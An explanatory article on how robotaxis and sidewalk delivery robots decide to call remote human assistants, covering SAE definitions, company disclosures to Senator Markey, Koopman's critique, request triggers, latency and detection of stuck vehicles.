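# How robotaxis and delivery robots decide to call remote assistance

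## What is remote assistance, and who is driving while it happens?

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver on board. A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled box that takes meals or parcels along the pavement. Both drive themselves for most of a trip. When the software cannot resolve a scene, it can send a message over the mobile network to someone in an operations centre, who looks through the vehicle's cameras and sends back an answer. The industry usually calls this remote assistance.

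Few outsiders knew much about remote assistance before February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to ask seven companies that run automated vehicles in the United States what their remote staff do. All seven had replied by the end of March, though often with gaps. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, summarises the replies.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. SAE shares the 2021 text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, with the international standards body ISO.

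SAE's taxonomy of driving automation centres on the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. This includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, recognising and classifying what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination or waypoint. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can do all of this work for a sustained period. SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS only for Level 3 and above. Robotaxi companies aim for Level 4, where nobody has to stand ready to take over.

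A Level 4 system only has to work within its operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists the usual conditions: geography, road type, speed range, weather and time of day.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, because a part has failed or the vehicle has left its domain, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. ISO and SAE don't specify what form the stop must take, so halting in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder and returning to the depot can all count. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to reach this state without human help. In theory, then, a robotaxi needs a remote human only to get moving again, not to be safe.

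Sidewalk robots are slow and light and can stop almost anywhere, so standing still is usually safe for them. A car, by contrast, becomes a hazard if it stops in a live traffic lane.

### Assisting and driving

The 2021 revision of J3016 was the first to define remote assistance and remote driving. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes both definitions. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information" that lets a trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

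During remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving, and the human's answer has no real-time deadline. In remote driving, a distant human works the steering and brakes, so a delay in the video link can cause a crash. As Bogdoll and colleagues read the standard, a Level 4 vehicle stays at Level 4 while someone assists it and drops to Level 1 or 2 when someone drives it remotely.

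The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, turned the first definition into operating guidance. In its best practice on remote assistance, AVSC (2023) describes a human who offers guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". It calls the conditions that lead a vehicle to ask for assistance "triggers".

Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, describes an example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines on the road lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The ADS sends its sensor data to a remote assistant and asks for confirmation. The assistant looks at the scene and replies that the vehicle may proceed, and the ADS follows the lines around the works. The consortium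 does not consider this job safety-critical, because nobody expects the assistant to spot a danger and step in, even though the assistant has given the vehicle permission to drive where the rules of the road usually forbid it.

Definitions of remote driving and remote assistance vary. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), counts even monitoring the road from afar as remote driving if the person does so in order to make an immediate safety-critical intervention. Someone who watches a screen with a finger on a stop button would be a remote driver under this definition. BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes such interventions. California's January draft is looser and lets a remote assistant prompt a vehicle towards a minimal risk condition without becoming a driver. The United Nations group writing rules for automated driving could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and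 "remote interaction", according to a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

### What each company's staff can do

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, plainly described to Markey the position most of the companies share. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that remote specialists can offer only information or advice, and that the truck acts on it only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should manoeuvre safely by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. The other six letters differ mainly in what the human may propose, except for Tesla's, which differs more fundamentally.

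| Company | What the remote human may do | Can the human drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one from the vehicle that goes beyond its pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path; in limited cases, direct it to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in ambiguous situations | No |
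| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path; specialists can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | No, according to Waymo |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

A Motional agent may suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area, and a May Mobility agent can approve behaviour that the vehicle would not choose on its own. The companies count both as advice because the ADS checks the suggestion against current conditions and may refuse it. May Mobility's system can also adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo's letter cites a video in which the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, then goes ahead once the road clears.

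Tesla told Markey that its staff do not drive its cars remotely in normal operation. In rare cases, after every other option has failed, an operator may take direct control for a short time, which is remote driving by J3016's definition. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes over, the ADS must grant access, and the operator can then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere, Tesla's letter is stricter and lists a stationary start among the conditions for direct input. Tesla allows direct control so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to reach it.

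Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of Waymo's US-based Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said on 17 February 2026 that nobody had ever used the tool outside training. The human starts the movement but does not steer continuously, which is presumably why Waymo still says it has no remote drivers. Tesla's forward and reverse "nudge" seems similar, and Tesla also lists it separately from direct control.

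Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. Waymo offers one outside check, a 2025 audit by the certification firm TÜV SÜD, which examined, among other things, whether the work of Waymo's agents counted as assistance or driving. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed it follows the AVSC best practice. This is useful evidence about procedures, but the industry wrote that best practice itself.

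### Watching and waiting

Remote assistance jobs differ in when the human gets involved, as well as in how much the human can do. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, separates two jobs that people tend to confuse when both are called "assistant". A supervisor watches the vehicle all the time and must notice trouble and intervene, whether or not the vehicle asks. A decider does not need to watch. The vehicle sends a question, the decider answers it, and the contact ends.

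Waymo's agents are deciders by this test. The company told Markey that its agents do not monitor a vehicle or group of vehicles to identify when it needs them. They wait in a pool, take a request, usually spend seconds on it, and return to the pool. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it.

Waiting for the software to request help saves money, because a full-time watcher for every car would cost about as much as a driver in every car. But the human then sees only the scenes that the software has flagged as doubtful. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and staff in the operations centre can't tell that car from one that is driving well. The vehicle may not stop in a minimal risk condition either, because it has to detect a problem first. A supervisor might notice the error,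 but a decider won't get the chance unless a passenger or bystander raises the alarm.

When the AVSC document came out, Koopman told AutoVision News, in otherwise favorable remarks, that frequent calls for help might be a problem for a company's costs but not for safety. He said the danger is a vehicle that should have called and is "driving confused without realizing it". In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) goes further and suggests that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed to ask for help.

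Waymo's automated driving system contacts remote assistance in ambiguous situations even when it could confidently proceed alone, so its threshold for asking is lower than J3016's "cannot manage". This should catch more of the doubtful cases, but it doesn't help when the software detects no ambiguity.

Zoox is harder to classify because it writes in its letter that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and gives help when requested, but also that the staff are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Both can be true if monitoring means tracking the fleet as a whole, such as where the cars are and whether they are in service. Zoox does not explain what its staff look at between requests, or what they would do if they saw a car in trouble that had not requested help.

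### Koopman's objection

Koopman (2026) claims in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that remote staff do parts of the driving and that the companies' wording hides this. He says he is not alleging that people overseas steer robotaxis through American streets.

Koopman's main example comes from San Francisco. A Waymo car sent a remote assistant a query about a traffic light, and the assistant answered that it was green when it was red. The car entered the junction, and there was a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had the right of way, but no serious injury. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light is normally the driver, so the assistant was driving. He would say the same of all remote assistance in current systems that involves the vehicle's motion.

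The standard gives him some support. Recognising and classifying objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and J3016 defines remote driving as performing "part or all" of that task. On this reading, a person who tells the car what colour a light is has done part of the driving. Bogdoll and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2021. They list object classification as an example of remote assistance, but add in a footnote that an assistant cannot supply a classification to the ADS, because classifying is the ADS's job. They call the matter unclear and place such systems in Levels 4 and 5. The text also allows the opposite reading, since a company can reply that a single answer to a single question is hardly "real-time performance" of anything.

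In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo states that its service does not rely on remote drivers and that its staff respond to specific requests with advice the system can use or reject. In its letter to Markey the same month, it added that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions, which the ADS handles by itself, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

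Koopman had already examined similar phrases after a Waymo executive testified to a Senate committee that February. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman writes that being "in charge of" the driving task is not the same as doing all of it. And if the human's answer is just "one additional input", then so is the accelerator pedal in a modern car, because a computer weighs its signal along with many others. Elsewhere Koopman argues that either the answer can change what the car does, in which case the person who gives it has a duty to take care, or asking for it was a waste of time.

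The companies' case depends on the vehicle's ability to reject a suggestion, which is more useful in some situations than in others. If a cyclist moves into the suggested path, the car's own sensors detect the cyclist, so it has grounds to reject the suggestion. But if the car asks about a traffic light that its software could not read with confidence, it has little to check the answer against, though it may still brake for cross traffic. Since a wrong answer can cause dangerous driving, remote assistants have a safety role, whatever their job title. Markey's office doubts the companies' assurances for a similar reason, and cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

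Koopman's label for a Waymo car waiting for help is less convincing. He suggests that the car arguably reverts to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds, but J3016 requires a Level 2 driver to supervise the system for as long as it is engaged, and Waymo's agents don't do that. Calling them drivers also makes it harder to explain how Tesla differs, since its operators can take direct control of a car.

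The label matters in court. According to Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, traffic offences, drink-driving law and the duty to report accidents can attach to a remote human if a statute names that person as the operator. Victims could then sue for negligence, as they would after an ordinary crash. Without such a person they may have to prove that the product was defective, which is the ground on which the companies would rather fight. (Yoshida, a journalist, works with Koopman on this subject.)

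California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April. The rules set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. In August, the industry's consortium, AVSC (2026), published a best practice for training remote assistants and assessing their performance.

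## What do operators say makes a robotaxi ask, and what does it ask?

The companies mostly describe the triggers for a request in general terms. In their letters to Senator Markey, none of the seven gave a full list of triggers or explained how uncertain the software must be before it sends a request. The table shows what they disclosed.

| Company | Trigger in general terms | Cases named in the letter |
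|---|---|---|
| Waymo | An ambiguous situation where more context may help | Obstacles, detected collisions, cabin occupancy and cleanliness checks |
| Motional | An ambiguous or novel situation | Odd traffic controls at pick-up and drop-off points, unusual static obstacles, emergency scenes |
| May Mobility | A manoeuvre outside pre-approved driving behaviour | None |
| Zoox | A need for additional input | None |
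| Nuro | Uncertainty or an unusual situation | None |
| Tesla | A call for help from the ADS or a rider | None |
| Aurora (trucks) | A situation that would benefit from human judgement | Unusual road closures |

### What sets off a request

Waymo's cars also send requests when the ADS could confidently proceed, so a request is weak evidence that the car was stuck or confused. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is therefore not material to judging the ADS. This argument would be more persuasive if Waymo published the number of requests by type, because outsiders could then distinguish requests to check for litter on the back seat from requests made when a car cannot find a way past a lorry.

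When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that may fall outside its set of pre-approved driving behaviour, a remote agent can approve the choice. This trigger doesn't depend on how uncertain the software is. The software might interpret a scene correctly and still need approval, for example because the only way past a parked van crosses a line that the vehicle may not normally cross. A rule like this is fairly easy to test, but it doesn't catch an ordinary manoeuvre based on a misread scene, because that manoeuvre is within the set.

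Waymo's *Fleet response*, a blog post from May 2024, includes a picture of a similar case, in which a car faces a truck on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but here an agent guides the car, apparently onto one, to make room for the truck.

Motional's most detailed example is of a slow-moving car that encounters unusual traffic controls in a pick-up and drop-off area. The car recognises the situation, stops, and sends the agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. Unusual static obstacles used to dominate Motional's requests, but the company reports that they now make up only about 6% of remote interactions.

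Roadworks also prompt requests at Zoox, which calls its remote assistance TeleGuidance and its assistants tacticians. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a New York Times description of what happens when a Zoox car meets a construction zone it has not seen before. A short message appears in a small coloured window at the side of a technician's screen, and the technician draws a line with the mouse to reroute the car around the works.

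Aurora describes a vehicle that stops at a junction where a guard is directing traffic, and keeps waiting. The system alerts a specialist that the vehicle has stopped mid-route. The specialist sees the guard waving traffic down another street and tells the vehicle to go that way. The trigger was a lack of progress, since the alert was about the stopped vehicle rather than the guard's signals. Waymo, by contrast, listed a crossing guard directing traffic among the common scenes its cars could already handle in 2024. Triggers depend on the software's abilities as well as the road scene, so any list of them will go out of date.

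Much less is public about Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a CNBC report that Cruise's centre in Arizona provided "wayfinding intel" or "help identifying an object".

Some triggers are events, such as a potential collision or another interruption to the trip. According to the passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the onboard software immediately notifies Waymo's operational teams when it detects one. Staff look through the car's cameras to work out why the trip has stopped and, if they can, help the ADS get going again, for instance by routing it away from an obstruction or through a multi-point turn. They can also play a message through the car's outside speakers asking another driver to back up.

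The collision alert is a confirmation check, in which the vehicle asks a human whether it has interpreted events correctly. Waymo told Markey that it designed the ADS to pull over after a detected collision with or without the confirmation. A slow or wrong answer should therefore not keep the vehicle from pulling over.

For Waymo's simplest requests, an assistant may only have to check whether anyone is in the cabin or whether it is clean. Motional's remote agents could not make these checks because they have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car.

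### When a human starts the contact

At some companies a remote assistant can also step in without a request. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), remote staff monitor driverless cars to make sure the cars stay within their operational design domain. If a car unexpectedly meets something outside that domain, either the car or the remote staff can start a manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

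The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, placed a similar duty on Zoox. An exemption that ran until 4 August 2026 let the company demonstrate its purpose-built robotaxis on public roads, but only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over (NHTSA, 2025). This may be what Zoox means when it writes that its staff "monitor" the fleet. They normally wait for a car to request help, but the exemption also required at least one of them to be ready to halt a vehicle, as a supervisor would.

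NHTSA also allowed remote driving in limited circumstances, to recover or reposition a vehicle or for other short field operations. This permission applies to staff whom Zoox sends to a vehicle, so it does not necessarily conflict with the company's statement that its tacticians never drive.

Each month, Zoox had to report to the regulator every unplanned input from a remote assistant, even a simple confirmation, and describe what had initiated it. The regulator should therefore have a much more detailed record of these triggers than Zoox has published.

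### Designs in the patents

Patents are far more detailed than the letters, but they describe designs that a company considered and wanted to protect, which may not be in use on any car on the road.

Fairfield, Herbach and Furman (2019), in *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations*, describe a vehicle that asks for help in a fixed set of situations. Waymo owns the patent, which goes back to an application of 2014. A situation can go into the set if the vehicle is able to do three things:

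- detect that it is in the situation
- ask a human a useful question about it
- interpret the answer automatically and carry on.

The inventors' main example is a left turn on a green light without a green arrow, where the car must give way to oncoming traffic. The car's sensors show that an oncoming car has pulled over at the side of the road, so the software already classifies the turn as safe. It sends a request anyway, because the other car would have the right of way if it moved, and a person watching the video can easily see whether it is parked. The car making the turn may wait until that person releases it.

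Other possible triggers include right turns on red, railway crossings, broken or undetected traffic lights, temporary stop signs, blocked lanes, accident sites, school buses, ambulances, and the sound of a siren or horn. A car that asked about all of these in a city would be asking constantly. Fairfield and colleagues accept that a company may use only a few triggers to limit delays, data use and the demand for staff. They also suggest that the vehicle could warn an assistant in advance about a turn on its planned route. Something like this may happen in practice, since NHTSA's definition of an unplanned input excludes help that Zoox arranged before the trip for a particular time or place.

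The patent's claims, the part with legal force, are much narrower than its examples and cover only a request to verify the number of passengers after a pick-up or drop-off. Waymo has since confirmed that it checks occupancy, but not that it does so in the way the patent describes.

A fixed set can miss situations because it contains only those that an engineer thought of beforehand. *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2016), an earlier patent granted to Google before Waymo became a separate company, instead describes a vehicle that asks for help when its confidence in its own operation is low. This approach needs no list and could in principle catch a scene that nobody foresaw, but it needs a reliable measure of confidence and would miss any scene that the software misreads with high confidence. Each design would catch some scenes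 that the other misses. Waymo's public descriptions are compatible with using both, but the company has not disclosed what its cars measure.

### A request from start to finish

Waymo's 2024 post gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, which could mean that a lane shifts sideways or that it closes. The car can detect the cones, but it may contact an agent to confirm which lane they are meant to close.

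While the car waits for an answer, it keeps using whatever information it has, and the scene may change or become clearer. For instance, a gap in the cones might turn out, from closer up, to be the start of a temporary lane. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests this way, before an agent answers.

This is consistent with the car asking early so that an answer is already on its way in case it needs one. Waymo has not published the exact share of requests that the car resolves before a human answers, or how often the car's own solution was right. Wrong advice is a risk mainly in the remaining requests, where the car is still unsure when the answer arrives.

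Whether the vehicle moves while it waits for an answer depends on the company and the situation. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they contact an agent, because they first make a safe manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. An Aurora truck on a freeway may still be moving, since it should pull off by itself if nobody answers.

Waymo's system then matches the request with an available agent certified for that type. Agents must pass a test for each type before they handle live requests, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they are certified to use. Difficult, urgent cases go to the Event Response Team.

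The agent who picks up the question about the cones sees live video from the car's outside cameras next to a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and so may notice if the software has put a cone in the wrong place. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps when the car has already passed an important sign. *Methods and systems for providing remote assistance to a stopped vehicle* (Dolgov and Herbach, 2021), a Waymo patent, describes a rewind mode for remote assistants, and the blog post shows that Waymo built a tool of this kind. Zoox's tacticians can see and hear what the ADS does, and see what it intends to do next.

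If the agent answers that the cones close the right-hand lane, the ADS has to plan its own way into another lane, so the answer affects the car's path indirectly, without telling it how to steer. The ADS also has to check the answer against live sensor data. If a road worker steps into the open lane, the car should wait, whatever the agent has replied. An answer can arrive too late to be useful, and May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands.

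According to a Zoox job notice, *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance*, the planning team fuses "human sensor" data with other data in real time to work out a solution. That means the planner treats the tactician's guidance as another input, alongside the cameras and other sensors.

Some situations take several exchanges. In Waymo's video of the car that waits for a cyclist, the car then reverses to make room, and the remote assistant proposes that it merge back onto the road.

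If advice does not solve the problem, a Waymo car may stop. It can later drive off by itself or wait for the company's roadside staff to collect it. A Motional car stays in its minimal risk condition while the company sends someone out. Motional also uses human-reviewed path plans as training data, hoping its cars will need to ask for help less often.

### What the human is asked

Waymo says its cars and agents communicate mainly through questions and answers. The disclosed requests range from questions that take one click to answer to tasks that require the human to work out a route.

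Some questions need only a **yes or no** answer, such as whether the cabin is empty, whether a collision happened, or, in the patent's left-turn example, whether the way is clear. These take little time to answer, and the software can easily interpret the response. But the car may be unable to catch a wrong answer, as when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in January 2026 after an assistant's mistake.

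Some requests give the human **a choice among proposals**. The question about the cones is one of these, because the agent picks out a lane. In an example from Fairfield and colleagues, a stopped car blocks the lane and the human chooses whether to pass it on the left or the right. A menu keeps the answer easy to process, but it can leave out the right option. Their treatment of a temporary stop sign allows for this by letting the human identify the sign as temporary, as a permanent one missing from the map, or as another object that the software mistook for a stop sign.

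Some robotaxis **propose a plan**, and a human accepts it or suggests another. This is the usual form of request at Motional and, for manoeuvres outside the pre-approved set, at May Mobility. The human has to judge the whole manoeuvre, which takes more thought than naming an object. Seeing a plan on the screen may also tempt the human to agree with it, and neither company has published how often its agents reject plans.

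In the most complex cases, a Waymo agent can propose a path for the car to consider, and a Zoox tactician can draw one. The human contributes most here because the car may have no workable plan of its own, but the car can check a drawn path against the kerbs, vehicles and people its sensors detect.

The same scene can lead to different kinds of request. At the construction site, a Waymo agent could indicate which lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a complete path through the site. Each of these gives the human more influence over where the car goes than the one before.

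Not everything a remote human sends is an answer to a question. Tesla's operators, for instance, can also lock or unlock the doors.

### Response time and latency

Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case delays, both from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it and from the human's input until the vehicle acts. Some answered with network latency, which is only the part of the delay that information spends travelling between the car and the assistant.

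Waymo puts its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels about 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. The route through the network affects the delay more than geographic distance does. Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency to the vehicles.

The response time is much longer. Waymo says the average time from the request until the advice reaches the ADS is "a matter of seconds", which includes transmission both ways and the time the agent needs to look at the scene and enter a response. Waymo gives no exact figure, but if the average were five seconds, a car still moving at 25 mph would travel about 56 metres before the advice arrived. Even for agents in the Philippines, transmission would take only about half a second of the five, so moving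 every agent to the United States would hardly shorten the wait.

| Company | Latency disclosed | Response time disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median of about 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (abroad), one way | On average, "a matter of seconds" |
| May Mobility | Generally 100 to 140 ms from vehicle to centre | None |
| Nuro | A total delay of a few hundred ms | None |
| Motional, Zoox, Tesla, Aurora | None | None |

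None of the companies gave a worst-case time. Half of Waymo's transmissions take longer than its median latency, and an average response time of seconds could include some requests that wait for minutes. Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request, but did not give Markey the results. NHTSA required Zoox to notify the agency whenever one of its robotaxis stood in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help.

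The companies commonly argue that delay matters less for advice than for remote driving. Zoox told Markey that even if a tactician works from outdated images, the robotaxi will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. This assurance is less convincing for a traffic light or a hand signal than for an obstacle, because the right answer may change in the few seconds a human needs to reply.

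## How does a robotaxi work out that it is stuck?

Companies measure the response times they quote from when the vehicle sends its request. A car may be stopped for much longer than the quoted time before its software identifies the stop as unusual.

### Why standing still is ambiguous

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a van on a narrow street. The van may be waiting at a red light that it hides from the car's cameras, it may be the last vehicle in a queue, or its driver may have double-parked and gone into a shop. For the first ten seconds, the sensors register much the same thing in each case: a stationary van and no room to pass without crossing the centre line. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, keeps the car stopped in all three cases, although waiting doesn't help if the van is parked.

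A car can also get stuck with nothing in front of it. If cones close its lane and a solid line separates it from the next one, every option the planner has, except standing still, breaks a rule. Speed alone can't distinguish this car from one waiting at a light.

Even after a stop, it can be hard to tell whether the car needed help. The California Public Utilities Commission counts "stoppage events", stops of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. In a January filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) objected that nobody can be sure in every case that the car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews each stop. The company added that its count for the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco may include cars in a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. If it takes an expert to decide afterwards whether a car needed help, the car's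 own software will sometimes misjudge this on the road.

### Signals a detector can use

A stuck detector has to combine several kinds of evidence, because each of them misleads in some situations.

| Signal | Why it suggests a blockage | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time without progress | Most ordinary stops end soon | Long red lights, gridlock |
| No feasible path | The planner finds no legal way forward without a collision | The obstacle may be about to move |
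| Repeated replanning | The planner keeps choosing a way round and dropping it | Oncoming traffic can spoil a good plan several times |
| Other cars passing | The drivers behind have decided that the obstacle will stay | Motorcycles also filter past ordinary queues |
| A light that has turned green | The usual reason for waiting has gone | The road beyond the junction may be full |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, has a very simple detector that by default reports a failure if the robot has not moved half a metre in ten seconds. That rule is reasonable in a warehouse, but a taxi using it would report a failure at almost every red light.

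A timer also needs a sensible definition of progress. A car that edges forward and then reverses because the gap is too tight has moved but made no progress, so the detector should measure distance gained along the route. At traffic lights, the timer should run only while the light is green, but it must not reset at each red. With 30-second green lights and a 60-second timeout, a timer that reset at each red would never reach the limit.

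A robotaxi with no feasible path can sometimes tell immediately that it is stuck, depending on what is in the way. Waiting may help if the obstacle is a van that could drive off, but not if it is a row of cones. If the only way past the cones breaks a rule that the car may not break without permission, waiting gains little and the car may as well ask at once. May Mobility's rule about manoeuvres outside the pre-approved set appears to work like this, since it doesn't depend on how long the vehicle has waited.

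Fairfield and colleagues' patent includes blocked lanes among its triggers for calling remote assistance, but a car needs some way to detect that it is stuck before it can recognise a blocked lane. The rewind mode in Dolgov and Herbach's patent on stopped vehicles would help the remote assistant judge whether a lane is blocked. Live video shows only a stationary van, while the previous minute of video may show it pulling up with its hazard lights on.

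Companies have confirmed much less. In Aurora's example of the guard at the junction, the system alerts a specialist because the truck has stopped mid-route. Waymo's onboard software detects interruptions to a trip, and Rider Support staff then contact the passengers, according to the company's filing. Neither company gives a time limit or names the signals that trigger the alert.

### How long should the car wait?

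An example with invented numbers shows how a company could choose a timeout. Suppose that 20% of stops are blockages that never clear without help. The other 80% clear by themselves after 30 seconds on average, with the same chance of clearing in each second they last.

Take 1,000 such stops. After t seconds all 200 blocked cars are still standing, along with 800 × e^(−t/30) of the others. The chance that a car still standing is truly blocked is therefore

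0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/30)).

| Time stopped | Ordinary stops not yet cleared | Chance that a standing car is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 800 | 20% |
| 30 seconds | 294 | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 108 | 65% |
| 90 seconds | 40 | 83% |
| 120 seconds | 15 | 93% |

The middle column also shows how many unneeded requests a company would get if its cars requested help after that long. With a timeout of 30 seconds, remote assistants would receive 494 requests, 294 of them unneeded. With a timeout of 120 seconds, they would receive 215, only 15 of them unneeded, but each of the 200 blocked cars would stand in the road for another 90 seconds before requesting help, blocking lanes for an extra five hours in total.

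Each extension of the timeout blocks the lane for longer per unneeded request avoided. Going from 30 to 60 seconds adds about 32 seconds of blocked lane for every unneeded request it avoids. Going from 60 to 90 seconds adds 88 seconds, and going from 90 to 120 adds nearly four minutes. A company that would accept one minute of blocked lane to avoid one unneeded request should therefore set its timeout at about a minute (the exact optimum is 30 × ln(60/7.5), or 62 seconds). The best timeout also depends on the place. Blocking the lane for a minute matters more on tram tracks or outside a fire station than in a side street, and on a fast road the car should probably request help as soon as it stops.

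Other signals can shorten the wait. After 20 seconds, the chance of a blockage is 33% based on waiting time alone. Suppose the car then detects another driver overtaking both it and the van, and that this happens five times as often at true blockages as at ordinary stops. The chance rises to 71%, which would take 68 seconds to reach based on waiting time alone. A detector that can recognise how other drivers behave can therefore request help much earlier without sending more unneeded requests.

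The example's result depends most on the assumed length of ordinary stops. If heavy traffic raises their average length from 30 seconds to five minutes, a car that has stood for 120 seconds has only a 27% chance of being truly blocked, instead of 93%. More than 500 of the 800 ordinary stops would still be going on then, and each would produce an unneeded request. A timeout that works well on a normal evening can therefore produce far too many requests after a football match, unless the software detects that traffic is slow everywhere.

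The commission's definition of a stoppage event also uses a two-minute threshold, as does NHTSA's requirement that Zoox report robotaxis stuck in a travel lane. Both thresholds are for reporting and don't determine when a car requests help, but they give companies a reason to resolve a stop before two minutes have passed.

### Cars that stood still for a long time

Cruise had some of the best-known early cases. Late on 28 June 2022, more than half a dozen of its cars stopped around the junction of Gough and Fulton streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees arrived and drove them away. Wired later reported that the cars had lost contact with a Cruise server. On 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the city's North Beach district. The company said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network, and the cars reportedly moved off after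 about 15 minutes.

Press coverage of the two incidents focused on the lost or delayed connection and doesn't establish whether any car tried to send a request. Even if the cars had correctly detected that they were stuck, it might have made no difference, because a car can't reach a remote assistant without a working connection. The clusters were part of a wider pattern. San Francisco's transportation and fire officials documented dozens of cases in the months before August 2023 in which automated vehicles stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

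Robotaxis of the same make also tend to get stuck together. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told a public hearing in March 2026 that when robotaxis travel in a line and the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest turn into "paperweights" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). This happens partly because a stop is ambiguous. The first car faces a real obstacle, but from behind, the scene looks like an ordinary queue. If the other cars wait for the first one and it needs room to reverse, none of them can move.

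Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes the longest stop at a single traffic light, in which a woman sat behind two stationary Waymo cars for 50 minutes. She filmed herself through ten green lights before she called 911, and posted the video on 20 May 2026. A camera behind the cars could not have captured a request for remote assistance, so the video doesn't show whether they had sent one, and it is not clear what finally got them moving.

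Still, missing ten green lights is about as strong a sign that a car is stuck as its software could get. Either the software did not treat this as a sign of trouble, or it did and the help was slow or ineffective. If the cars never requested help, the detector needs fixing, perhaps because its timer resets at each red light. But if they requested it at the first green light, the problem is how the operations centre responded.

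The trouble was much larger on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4000 Cars on the Road*. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, by the end of the display, Waymo's cars were stuck in travel lanes and the city's shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock.

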